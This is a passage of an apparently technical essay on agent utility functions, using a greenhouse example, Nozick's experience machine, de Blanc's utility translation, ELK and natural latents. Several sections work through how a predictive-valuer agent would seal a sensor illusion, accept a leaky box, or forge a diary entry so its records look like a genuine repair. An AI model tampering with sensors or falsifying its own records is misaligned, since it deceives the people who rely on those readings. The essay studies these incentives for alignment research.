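The predictive valuer's utilities match the last column of the matrix. It values a state at the probability that the gauge would read "good" after an attempt to remove a box, even if it never makes that attempt. If it fitted the removable box and never tried to remove the box, it would see only "good" readings but still count the result as worthless. The objection that an agent with values tied to observations would welcome any perfect-looking illusion is therefore wrong about this agent.

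The definition permits any utility for D, so assigning it 0 was a choice. Any utility below 0.9 makes the repair better than the removable box, but a predictive valuer could also assign D a utility of 1 and behave like the observation valuer. Grouping states by their predictions therefore makes it possible to reject a removable illusion, but doesn't guarantee it.

The definition leaves no such freedom about L. Whatever utility the agent gives to a healthy greenhouse, it must also give to a dead one behind a sealed box. A more reliable repair would not change the agent's choice. If the repair worked 999 times in 1,000, the sealed box would still be better by 0.001, and even a repair that never failed would only tie with it. The agent would choose the repair only if the box cost more.

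The two versions of Nozick's machine differ in much the same way. The 1974 machine lets its users out every two years, so life in it predicts waking up in a tank, which an ordinary life doesn't. A predictive valuer can value it less for that reason. The 1989 machine lasts for the rest of the user's life, and if nothing the user does can expose it, a predictive valuer must value that life as highly as a real one with the same predictions.

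### The incentive to seal an illusion

Suppose someone else has already fitted a removable box, so the agent begins in D. The agent can now buy a seal that turns the box into a sealed one, moving the world from D to L. The seal does nothing in the other three states, so adding this action doesn't change the groups.

Buying the seal raises the predictive valuer's utility from 0 to 1 per step, even though the tomatoes stay dead, so the agent would pay any price below that gain. If it could instead remove the box and attempt the repair, it would expect only 0.9, so it would choose the seal unless the seal cost at least 0.1 more than the repair. The world-state valuer would not pay for a seal. Nor would the observation valuer, which already receives "good" readings, unless it expected that someone might remove the box.

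Changing the utilities cannot remove this incentive without also removing the agent's objection to the box. Because *u*(L) = *u*(G),

*u*(L) − *u*(D) = *u*(G) − *u*(D).

The right-hand side is what the agent would give up to have a healthy greenhouse instead of a removable illusion. The left-hand side is what it would give up to make the illusion permanent. An agent that cares a great deal about avoiding removable illusions must care just as much about making such an illusion permanent once it is in one.

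Suppose the deceived businessman discovers that his wife is unfaithful and his partner is stealing from him. He could destroy every letter and account book that might ever expose them, along with his own memory of the discovery. If he were a predictive valuer and the destruction were complete, he would have to regard this as just as good as having a faithful wife and an honest partner. It is hard to accept that this describes what he wanted from either of them.

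A designer could try to prevent this by subtracting utility whenever the agent buys a seal, since Dewey's utility functions can depend on actions. But a history that includes buying the seal can give every test the same probability as one that includes a successful repair. An agent that values the two histories differently is no longer a predictive valuer.

### Utilities that predictions cannot express

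The problem with L is one case of a wider limitation. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, prove that some rewards defined on hidden states are not functions of test probabilities. Their proof uses a world with only one possible observation, where every test has probability 1 in every state. The predictions never change, even if the reward does, so a predictive valuer in that world would have to be indifferent to everything that could happen.

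The paper also gives an example without deception. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, earning one reward for picking up a load at one end and another for delivering it to the opposite end. Its observations never show whether it is carrying a load. The model has ten hidden states, two for each cell, depending on whether the agent is carrying a load. The predictive grouping merges these into five, one for each cell. The agent could remember picking up the load, but the grouping discards this information because carrying a load doesn't affect later observations.

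Baisero and Amato calculate the weighted sum of test probabilities that most closely approximates the true reward. This approximation gives half the reward at each end of the corridor whether or not the agent is carrying anything, and an agent that maximizes it walks to one end and stays there. Under the true reward, this agent scored 0.6, while the best policy scored 4.5 and choosing actions at random scored 1.2. They examined 63 problems, most of them from a standard collection, and in 8 of these the reward could not be written exactly as a weighted sum of test probabilities.

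Applying the same approximation to the world-state valuer's utilities replaces 1 for G and 0 for L with 0.5 for each. The repair is then worth 0.45 and the sealed box 0.5, so the agent still fits the box.

Baisero and Amato solve this by predicting rewards along with observations, without letting the agent observe the rewards. States that lead to different rewards then stay separate even if they always look alike. The grouping procedure can do the same by starting with groups of states that share both a utility and a reading. In the greenhouse, either method would separate L from G, and the agent would attempt the repair.

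This works only if someone has already assigned a utility to each hidden state. The agent is then a world-state valuer, and if it adopts a new model, its utilities will need translating into the new model's hidden states. A predictive valuer needs less translation, because two models with entirely different hidden states can still make the same predictions for every test.

### Mill and Lewis on possible observations

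Observations that nobody makes had long been central to philosophers' theories of matter and meaning, though not of value. In *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*, John Stuart Mill (1865) sets out to explain why people believe in a world outside their minds. He describes seeing a piece of white paper on a table and then going into another room. He no longer has the sensations, but he is convinced that he would have them again if he went back, and that this has been true the whole time he was away. He concludes that matter is "a Permanent Possibility of Sensation".

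In the same chapter, Mill writes that these possibilities are "the important thing to me in the world", while present sensations are fleeting and mostly unimportant. Corn ripens whether or not anyone is there, and its ripening creates a new possibility of food. A predictive valuer could say the same about tomatoes behind a closed door. But Mill was analysing what people believe, and in ethics he was a hedonist.

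Mill's possibilities also include more than the tests in the greenhouse. His belief that Calcutta exists amounts to the belief that if he were suddenly transported there, he would have the sensations that would lead him to say so, even if he has no means of making the journey. Other people's possible sensations count too, and the fact that people share them is part of what makes the world seem external. By this standard G and L are different, because if the gardener were suddenly transported inside the greenhouse, or a neighbour walked in, they would find living plants in one case and dead plants in the other.

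An agent that counted such possibilities could refuse the sealed box, but it would lose some of the advantage of relying on predictions. It can check a prediction about a test by running the test, at least in principle, but it cannot check what it would see in circumstances that none of its actions can bring about. For those it has to trust its world model, just as an agent that values world states does. Someone would also have to decide which circumstances count. If the illusion comes from a machine that controls everything a person experiences, the relevant possibility is being outside the machine, which the seal rules out.

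The American philosopher C. I. Lewis came closer to the modern notion of a test in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*, he analysed a claim about an object as an indefinitely large set of conditional predictions of the form "given appearance *S*, if *A*, then in all probability *E*". For example, the claim that there is a sheet of paper in front of someone implies that if they seem to feel it, and seem to pick it up and tear it, they will probably seem to see or feel torn paper. Such a conditional can be true even if nobody takes the action. Successful predictions make the claim about the paper more probable, but no number of them makes it certain.

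Lewis's conditionals differ from tests in a world model in two ways. They begin with an appearance, whereas a test begins from a state or a history. Also, Lewis treats the action as an experience, such as seeming to reach for a doorknob, so the analysis doesn't assume that the person has a body or that the doorknob exists.

W. V. Quine objected that a single claim about the world predicts nothing without background assumptions, such as assumptions about the conditions of observation. For example, "The tomatoes are alive" predicts a "good" reading only if the gauge works and nobody has put a box on it. This is a serious problem for analysing claims one at a time. It is less serious for predictive states, because a state in a world model already specifies the gauge and the box along with the tomatoes. Its predictions depend on the whole model, which is roughly how Quine thought all predictions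 work.

Lewis's theory of value shows that someone can accept this kind of analysis without being a predictive valuer. He counted the felt goodness or badness of an experience as part of what is directly given to the person who has it. He held that only experience is good in itself, and that objects are good because of the experiences they make possible. A gardener who followed Lewis could agree that D and G differ, since different predictions are true of them, and that the tomatoes in D are dead. But if nobody ever removed the box or went inside, and everyone's experiences were the same as in G, she would have no reason to think that D contained less of what is good in itself.

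## Matching an old utility function to a new world model

A gardener who wants living tomatoes, regardless of what anyone experiences, needs a utility function that refers to the tomatoes. Her world model describes them as hidden states, which may disappear when she adopts a better model. *Utility translation* means assigning utilities to the states of a new model by matching them to the states of the old one. De Blanc's 2011 procedure for doing this gives a sensible answer in a simple case, but if the new model includes a sealed illusion, it can assign the illusion the same utility as the real thing.

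### Two models and two maps

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. A model has a table of transition probabilities *T*<sup>*x*</sup> for each action *x*, and one table *A* that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Each column of a table corresponds to one state and sums to 1. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one. Both models use the same actions and observations, because these depend on the agent's body, not on its theory of the world.

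The translation uses a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, in which case it gives a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

*u*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>r</sub> φ(*r* | *s*) × *u*<sub>0</sub>(*r*)

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should do so approximately.

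To measure how well φ does this, the procedure adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ<sup>−1</sup>, although it need not be a true inverse.) The old model can then stand in for the new one when predicting the effect of an action:

1. Use φ to turn the new state into a distribution over old states.
2. Apply the old model's transition table for the action.
3. Use ψ to turn the result into a distribution over new states.

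The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The new model should also be able to stand in for the old one, and matched states should predict similar observations.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another. If *P* is the true distribution and *Q* the approximation, it is

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *P*(*i*) × ln(*P*(*i*)/*Q*(*i*)).

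It is zero when the two are the same, and infinite when *Q* rules out something that *P* allows. If *P* is certain of one outcome and *Q* gives that outcome probability *q*, the divergence is −ln *q*. For two tables, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps is the one that minimizes

Σ<sub>x</sub> [*D*(*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ ψ*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>φ) + *D*(*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ φ*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup>ψ)] + *D*(*A*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>0</sub>φ) + *D*(*A*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>1</sub>ψ).

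The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description. The printed formula has an extra map in each that generally doesn't fit the sizes of the tables.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. The obvious translation of its goal is still to go to the right end, though de Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than expected.

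De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the total. The search found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor map to the ends of the old one, the second cell maps to the old second cell, and the fourth maps to the old third cell. The middle cell maps to the old second and third cells with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as intuition suggests.

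De Blanc also notes that mapping a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell maps back to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and otherwise nearly always to one of its neighbours. A goal near the middle would also translate less precisely. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the fourth of the five would have a utility of 1 and the middle one about a half.

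De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it isn't feasible to compute for large models. The corridor is also an easy case, because the agent wants to be in a place it can recognize by sight.

### Translating a sealed illusion

De Blanc doesn't apply the method to illusions, so the example here is original. Suppose the greenhouse agent starts with a model that has only two states, B (bad condition, gauge reads "bad") with utility 0 and G (good condition, gauge reads "good") with utility 1. It can wait, repair the greenhouse or seal the gauge, and in this version repairs always work. The agent has noticed that the gauge always reads "good" once sealed, and has concluded that sealing it improves the greenhouse.

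It then adopts a better model, which adds the state L, in which the greenhouse is in bad condition behind a sealed box.

| Action in state B | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | stays in B | stays in B |
| Repair | moves to G | moves to G |
| Seal | moves to G | moves to L |

In both models, no action changes G, and in the new model no action changes L.

Let B and G map to themselves. If φ sent L to B, the old model would predict a "bad" reading in a state where the new model gives a "good" one probability 1, and the divergence would be infinite. Splitting L between B and G makes the divergence finite, but sending L wholly to G makes it smaller. The best φ therefore treats L as G.

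On the way back, ψ has to divide the old G between the new G and L. Let *q* be the share that goes to G. The new model has nine combinations of a state and an action. One of them, waiting in B, leads to B. Four lead to G, and each costs −ln *q*. The other four lead to L, and each costs −ln(1 − *q*). All the remaining terms are zero, so the total is

−4 ln *q* − 4 ln(1 − *q*).

This reaches its minimum of 8 ln 2, or about 5.55 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), when *q* is 1/2. The old "good condition" therefore corresponds equally to a healthy greenhouse and to a dead one behind a sealed gauge.

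φ sends L to G, so the translated utility of L is 1, and the agent is indifferent between repairing the greenhouse and sealing the gauge. If repairs worked only nine times in ten, ψ would divide G slightly less evenly, but φ would still send L to G, and the agent would seal the gauge.

The method can partly detect a removable illusion. Suppose the new state is D instead of L, and the actions are to wait, repair the greenhouse, fit a box and remove it. In the old model, fitting the box moved B to G, and removing it changed nothing. In the new model, fitting the box moves B to D, removing it moves D back to B, and repairs have no effect while the box is on. With B and G again mapped to themselves, the best φ maps D to G with probability about 0.80 and to B with probability about 0.20. The agent would then prefer a repair, which is worth 1, to a removable box, which is worth about 0.80.

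That figure depends little on how much anyone minds being deceived. De Blanc's total gives every action the same weight, so adding actions that do nothing would push the utility of D closer to 1.

The method is not entirely to blame for the sealed case. B and G are not predictively equivalent, so an agent that cares about tomatoes and an agent that cares about what the gauge would show could both have started with the same utility function. Only L separates the two agents, and the old model had no L, so something other than the old utilities and the two models' predictions has to determine the utility of L.

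### Remedies and their price

A gardener who cared about the tomatoes would want L to map to B, but de Blanc's total is infinite for that match, which rules it out. A method that produces this match must tolerate a disagreement about what the gauge reads, and that tolerance needs a justification.

Leaving a new state without a utility unless it has a clear counterpart would be cautious, but it would also remove the utility of a healthy greenhouse, because G and L are equally good candidates for the old "good condition". The agent would also need a number for these states to plan. *Ontology identification* uses the agent that wants diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms to show what happens if they all get the same constant. An agent whose utility is constant across all universes made of quarks behaves exactly like one that is certain it doesn't live in such a universe. It stops caring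 about nearly everything it believes could be real and acts on the small remaining probability that the old model was right. De Blanc suggests that designers might instead give utilities to some states of a single model and have the agent generalize to the rest, but leaves open how.

Rewards defined by observable consequences, as in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, need no translation, but using them means giving up on L from the start. They also have another drawback, which the essay illustrates with a bodyguard robot that can sometimes save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever once it is destroyed, all the states after its destruction have the same observable consequences. They must then have the same reward whether the person lives or dies, so the robot has no more reason to sacrifice itself when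 this would save the person than when it would not. The essay discusses giving these states different rewards, which would make the rewards impossible to learn about.

Causal structure gives a reason to separate G from L. *Ontology identification* suggests limiting an agent's hypotheses to a language of causes and effects, in which a utility function could refer to "the causes of pictures of diamonds". In the greenhouse, such a model would have separate variables for the plants, the box and the reading. If the translation had to match the plants' condition in the old model with their condition in the new one, L would map to B.

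Someone still has to choose the right variable. "Whatever causes the 'good' readings" refers to healthy plants in G but to the box in L. "Whatever has usually caused them" works only if most of the agent's past readings were genuine. Even in a causal language, the simplest explanation might be a model of a computer running some other program. The plants would then be somewhere inside that program, where the utility function can't be matched to them.

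Designers could also prefer simple maps, but simplicity may favour the wrong one. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to Christiano and colleagues' problem of eliciting latent knowledge, describes a hypothetical search for a map from an AI's network of variables to a human's. The search might find the human simulator instead of an honest translation. This happens to L, since someone who knew only about B and G would infer G from a "good" reading. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* adds that strictly requiring simplicity could exclude the honest map, because translating from a very large and sophisticated model may take a long description.

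Rewarding maps for separating more states doesn't help much either. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding translators whose answers vary more, but a translator could earn this reward by answering at random. In the greenhouse, a map could separate G from L and still swap them.

The last option is to ask the designer. If the agent asked whether dead tomatoes behind a jammed gauge count as a good greenhouse, the gardener would say no, and that would settle the utility of L. But the agent can phrase the question that way only if it already knows which variable in its new model corresponds to dead tomatoes. De Blanc notes that programmers will usually understand a model they designed, but not necessarily one that the agent learned. Matching a written description to learned variables, as in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also requires knowing what those variables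 correspond to.

An agent without this knowledge could show people what each outcome would look like. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. One world includes a genocide in a distant country, but the person doesn't notice it and ranks that world as highly as one without it. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures show mass graves, usually in news broadcasts, so the AI learns that people prefer atrocities to stay out of the news. If people ranked the AI's actions instead, they would have to predict the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their world model. The essay's example is a premodern thinker confronted with genetic engineering.

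*Ontology identification* notes a further difficulty. The agent's idea of a programmer is also part of the old model, so if it defined programmers as things made of fundamental carbon atoms, it may not be able to find any programmers to ask.

Even so, some questions can probably be answered only by asking. Once an agent that wants carbon learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. The article compares this to people deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that make up a person. In both cases, the facts may be clear and still leave a decision about values that the old category never required. L requires a decision of this kind.

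### Natural latents

A utility function can need translating even without new physics. According to *Embedded Agency*, everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs. These models never line up perfectly with models of atoms. Yet some high-level concepts carry over from one theory to another, and people with different theories can usually work out what the others are talking about.

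Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a hidden variable, or *latent*, in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probability to every combination of values of two observable variables, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Each agent uses a latent to explain how *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are related, but the two latents may be completely different.

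A *natural latent* is a hidden variable that explains how several observable parts of the world are related and that can be recovered even if one part is left out. For two observables, a natural latent Λ meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>.
- **Redundancy:** *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

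Their standard example is a gas in equilibrium, where the two observables are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Measuring the temperature of either region gives the temperature of the whole gas. Once someone knows the temperature, learning the positions of the molecules in one region gives them almost no more information about those in the other. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

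Other variables meet only one of the conditions. A full description of the molecules in the first region satisfies mediation, since someone who has it can learn nothing more about the second region from the first. It fails redundancy because nobody could work it out from the second region. Whether the gas is above freezing point satisfies redundancy, because either region is enough to find out, but it fails mediation because, even among gases above freezing, a very hot region suggests that the other is very hot.

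A mediating variable contains all the information that the two observables share, and a redundant variable contains only shared information. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediating variable determines every redundant variable. A natural latent is both, so it contains the least information of any mediating variable and the most of any redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same observables determine each other, so they must contain the same information.

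Translation is therefore guaranteed if Alice's latent is natural, since it is then a function of whatever latent Bob uses, as long as his satisfies mediation and they agree on the observables. Among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub> and also of *X*<sub>2</sub>, which is the redundancy condition.

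The result still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The median of each batch is in effect the side that came up more often. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the other. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

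For an agent facing an ontological crisis, this is more useful than a search for the best overall match. Suppose its old model correctly predicted two parts of the world, and its new model fully explains how those parts are related. If the agent had attached its utility function to a natural latent over those parts, that variable is certain to have a counterpart in the new model, however strange the rest of the model is. But the agent may not have had a natural latent to use, because an exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each part separately and accounts for everything the parts have in common.

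Recent work extends the theory to latents that contain some randomness of their own. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that whenever two observables have an approximate natural latent of this kind, they also have one that is fully determined by the observables. The total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771, a bound that later proofs reduced to 96. This bound is still loose, since an error of 0.01 bits could become 0.96 bits, almost as much information as the result of a coin toss. Numerical tests suggest the true factor is about 2. Condensation, a related theory that *A summary of Condensation* compares with natural latents, also gives conditions under which two agents will use the same hidden variables.

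### Choosing the observables

The guarantee applies only to a chosen set of observables, and that choice determines whether a simulation counts as the same thing as what it simulates. Suppose, in another original example, that the greenhouse has a camera as well as a gauge. Each shows "good" or "bad" with equal probability, and they always agree. Alice thinks the sensors work, so she attributes both readings to the condition of the plants. Bob thinks that a sealed machine produces both readings from a setting in its program, and that the plants are equally likely to live or die whatever the setting is.

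| Observables | Alice's natural latent | Bob's natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge and camera | condition of the plants | setting of the program |
| Gauge and plants | condition of the plants | nothing, because they are unrelated |

If the observables are the gauge and the camera, Alice and Bob make the same predictions. The condition of the plants is a natural latent in Alice's model, and the setting of the program is a natural latent in Bob's, so each is a function of the other. A utility function that gives 1 to healthy plants in Alice's model would give 1 to a program set to "good" in Bob's. Likewise, if the only observables are the sensory inputs of someone in an experience machine, a friend and a perfect simulation of that friend correspond to the same latent.

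If the observables are the gauge and the plants as a neighbour would find them on walking in, Alice and Bob no longer agree. Alice expects the gauge to match the plants (one bit of shared information in her model), while Bob expects no connection (zero bits), so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this disagreement, since their agents need to agree only about the observables in question.

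Two agents can have very different natural latents even when neither is completely certain of its view. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, but gives a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>50</sup> to the output being unrelated to it. The other is almost sure that the output is unrelated, and gives the same small probability to its being a copy. About 50 bits of evidence separate the two views, but the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's contains none. An agent that learned its senses were not connected to the world could go through a similar change, and its new world model would then have no latent matching the one its utility function was defined on.

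One reader replies in the essay's comments that these agents really do believe in very different worlds, so their concepts should differ. That seems right, but it means that natural latents help least with the discovery that makes an illusion matter. The essay does show that one way of constructing the latents limits how far they can disagree, although the limit weakens as the number of observables grows.

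A single agent that takes both possibilities seriously has a different problem. Suppose it gives B a probability of 0.50, G a probability of 0.49 and L a probability of 0.01, and the observables are the gauge and the plants. No exact natural latent exists, because the gauge and the plants are related but don't always agree. Two variables come close, whether the plants are alive and whether the gauge reads "good". Both satisfy mediation exactly, and knowing either one leaves an average uncertainty of 0.071 bits about the other.

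The two variables are therefore almost equally natural by the theory's standards, and they differ only in L. As long as sealed illusions are rare, it matters little which variable a utility function refers to. But an agent that can install a sealed box controls how common L is, so the difference matters a great deal for that agent.

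## Leaks, memory and compression

The sealed box in the greenhouse never lets a true reading through, but a real device would probably fail now and then. Under the exact definition of predictive equivalence, a predictive valuer can refuse any box that would ever fail. In practice it may not refuse, because an agent that looks only a short way ahead, or has little memory, can become unable to tell a nearly perfect illusion from reality.

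### A box that leaks

Suppose the agent can fit a box that it can't remove, but that shows the true reading with probability *e* at each step. Call the resulting state K. The greenhouse is in bad condition, and the gauge reads "good" except when the box leaks. (The calculations about this box, and about the diary below, are original.) The chance of at least one "bad" reading within *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

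If *e* is 0.001, this probability is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. One "bad" reading is enough to reveal the box, because a healthy greenhouse never produces one.

However small *e* is, exact grouping keeps K apart from G, because waiting can produce a "bad" reading in K but never in G. A predictive valuer can therefore assign K a utility of 0, but then its preferences change abruptly when the leak stops. It gives no value to a box that leaks once in a billion steps, yet must value a box that never leaks as much as a healthy greenhouse. An agent in K would therefore give up as much to stop the leak completely as it would to have living tomatoes.

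Over a short horizon, K and G barely differ. Suppose the designers set the utility of each state to the probability that, after an attempt to remove any box, the gauge would read "good" for the next *n* steps. G and L then have a utility of 1, B and D have 0, and K has (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The repair is still worth 0.9. With *e* at 0.001 and a horizon of 100 steps, the leaky box is worth 0.905, so the agent fits it. At that leak rate, the agent prefers the repair only if it looks at least 106 steps ahead. A longer horizon just lowers the rate of leaks that the agent will accept. Looking 1,000 steps ahead, it would still choose a box that leaked less than about once in 9,500 steps.

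### Trading memory for prediction

An agent with a long horizon may still drop the difference to save memory. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) describes how to shorten a signal while keeping the information it carries about something else. For example, someone who needs only the words from a recording of speech can keep a transcript, which takes far less memory.

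Let *X* be the original signal, *Y* the thing that matters and *T* the summary. The *mutual information* I(*A*; *B*) is the number of bits by which learning *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*, on average. The best summary minimizes

I(*T*; *X*) − β × I(*T*; *Y*).

The first term is the memory used. The second contains the information kept about *Y*, so β is the number of bits of memory that one bit about *Y* is worth. If β is 0, the best summary puts everything into a single group. As β increases, the summary keeps finer distinctions.

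If *X* is an agent's history and *Y* its future observations, the information bottleneck method trades memory against prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) relate the method to causal states in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*. When β is unlimited, the shortest of the best summaries merges only histories that lead to the same predictions, so its groups are the causal states. The summary can also merge histories that lead to merely similar predictions when β is smaller.

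Suppose the agent's history shows whether the world is in G or K, and the two are equally likely. The agent could store this in one bit of memory. The table shows how much that bit would improve its predictions while it waits, when *e* is 0.001.

| Steps ahead | Chance of a "bad" reading in K | Bits of prediction gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.005 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.05 |
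| 1,000 | 63% | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost 1 |

Over 100 steps, the agent gains only about 0.05 bits. If it has to keep the whole bit or none of it, keeping it is worthwhile only when β is above 20. On a tight memory budget, almost anything else would be a better use of the space. For example, recording which of two equally likely songs the radio would play next would gain the agent a full bit.

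An agent that drops the bit has a single state, M, in place of G and K. If de Blanc's procedure matched M equally with both, M would have a utility of 0.5. The agent would then choose the leaky box, because it leads to M more reliably than the repair does. Translating utilities into a minimal model can therefore erase a difference that later observations would reveal.

The designers could prevent this by choosing a different *Y*. If *Y* were the condition of the plants, the stored bit would carry a full bit of information about *Y*, and any β above 1 would be enough to keep it. But Tishby and colleagues assume that the user already knows the joint probabilities of *X* and *Y*. To know these for the plants, the designers would already need a world model and a way to find the plants in it.

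### Histories that a predictor merges

The histories "sealed, then good" and "repaired, then good" lead to the same predictions, so they share a minimal predictive state. A utility function over whole histories, such as Dewey's, can still assign higher utility to the repair without referring to hidden states.

A diary can make the two histories differ for a predictive valuer as well. Suppose the agent writes down what it did and can reread the entry at any time. Reading the diary is a test, and the result is "sealed" in one history and "repaired" in the other. The predicted observations therefore differ between the histories, so a predictive valuer may prefer the repair.

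This works only as long as the diary is readable and true. If the agent seals the gauge and writes "repaired", its new state leads to the same predictions as a healthy greenhouse with an accurate diary, so a predictive valuer must value the two equally. It would therefore seal the gauge and forge the entry, unless the forgery took a lot of effort or resources. An agent with a utility function over whole histories has no such incentive, because its history would include both the sealing and the forgery.

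People's memories can also serve as a diary. If users of the experience machine remembered entering it, recalling that would be an experience that nobody living the same life in reality would have. The machine must therefore erase the memory for the two lives to contain the same experiences. Nozick included the erasure for a different reason, to protect the user's pleasures.

Erasing a single memory might not be enough. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw points out that an ordinary person would find it odd to seem to rush up mountains or rival Proust as a novelist. To someone who remembers being ordinary, sudden brilliance would be evidence that something was wrong. Belshaw argues that a convincing machine would have to alter its users' minds so deeply that they might not survive as the same people. Buscicchi replies, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the thought experiment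 implicitly stipulates that they survive. That is a fair reply if the question is about well-being, but the machine would still have to erase more of someone's past to give them more extraordinary experiences.

### Losses from prediction and from minimality

The next table shows which pairs of possibilities an agent can tell apart if it stores its whole history, a minimal predictive state, or a compressed state with a 100-step horizon and β below 20.

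| Possibilities | Whole history | Minimal predictive state | Compressed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired the greenhouse, or fitted a leaky box | separate | separate | merged |
| The agent repaired the greenhouse, or sealed the gauge | separate | merged | merged |
| The greenhouse recovered overnight, or a stranger sealed the gauge | merged | merged | merged |

No record of the agent's actions and observations could reveal that the stranger sealed the gauge, and neither could any prediction about what the agent will observe. Relying on observations at all causes this loss. When the agent seals the gauge itself, its history includes that action, but the minimal state omits it because it doesn't improve any prediction.

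Accurate prediction doesn't require this second loss, since an agent that remembers everything predicts just as well. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) illustrates this with a process that produces a 0 or a 1 at each step, where the probabilities depend on the previous two values. A predictor that distinguished eight recent histories did no better than one with four states, while two states were too few. Of all the ways to group the eight histories, the four states scored best on a measure that rewarded both prediction and moderate compression.

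Designers who want an agent to care about how it obtained its readings can let it store more than the minimal state and define utility on the extra information. This uses more memory, and the designers still have to recognize which actions falsify a reading. But they never have to translate a utility function over histories into a new world model.

### What trained networks keep

A trained network may store more or less than an ideal predictor needs. Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or other symbol) in a sequence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. They calculated what an ideal observer would believe about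 the hidden state at each point, and tested whether a linear function of the network's internal activity could recover that belief.

One process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An ideal observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not the distances between predictions of the next bit (*R*² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues explain that a difference between beliefs that doesn't affect the next token can affect a later one, so a network that discarded it would eventually predict worse.

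Large language models can form similar representations of processes they were never trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden processes. Linear functions of the models' activity recovered the ideal beliefs with an *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99. When they replaced the represented belief with another, the model's predictions shifted towards those that the new belief implied. The researchers leave open whether the information that doesn't bear on the next token affects later predictions.

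Networks can also drop distinctions that would improve their predictions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built each token from the outputs of five independent processes, then replaced some tokens with random ones. A network can track the five processes separately in 10 dimensions of its internal activity. But the random tokens create correlations between beliefs about different processes, and representing the correlated beliefs fully can take 242 dimensions. Early in training, the networks used about 10 dimensions. They continued to use about 10 when random tokens were rare, and used more only when random tokens were common enough for the simpler representation to lose significant accuracy. This resembles dropping the bit about the leaky box, since in both cases a predictor gives up a little accuracy for a simpler representation.

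In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found an even coarser grouping in networks trained on the board game Othello. They trained the networks further to reproduce the board. When a network predicted the wrong board, that board often still allowed the same legal next moves as the true one. Two such boards can allow different moves later, so a utility function defined on this grouping could ignore differences that a few more moves would reveal. However, the experiment measured how the networks adapted to a new task, so the networks may have stored more information than they used.

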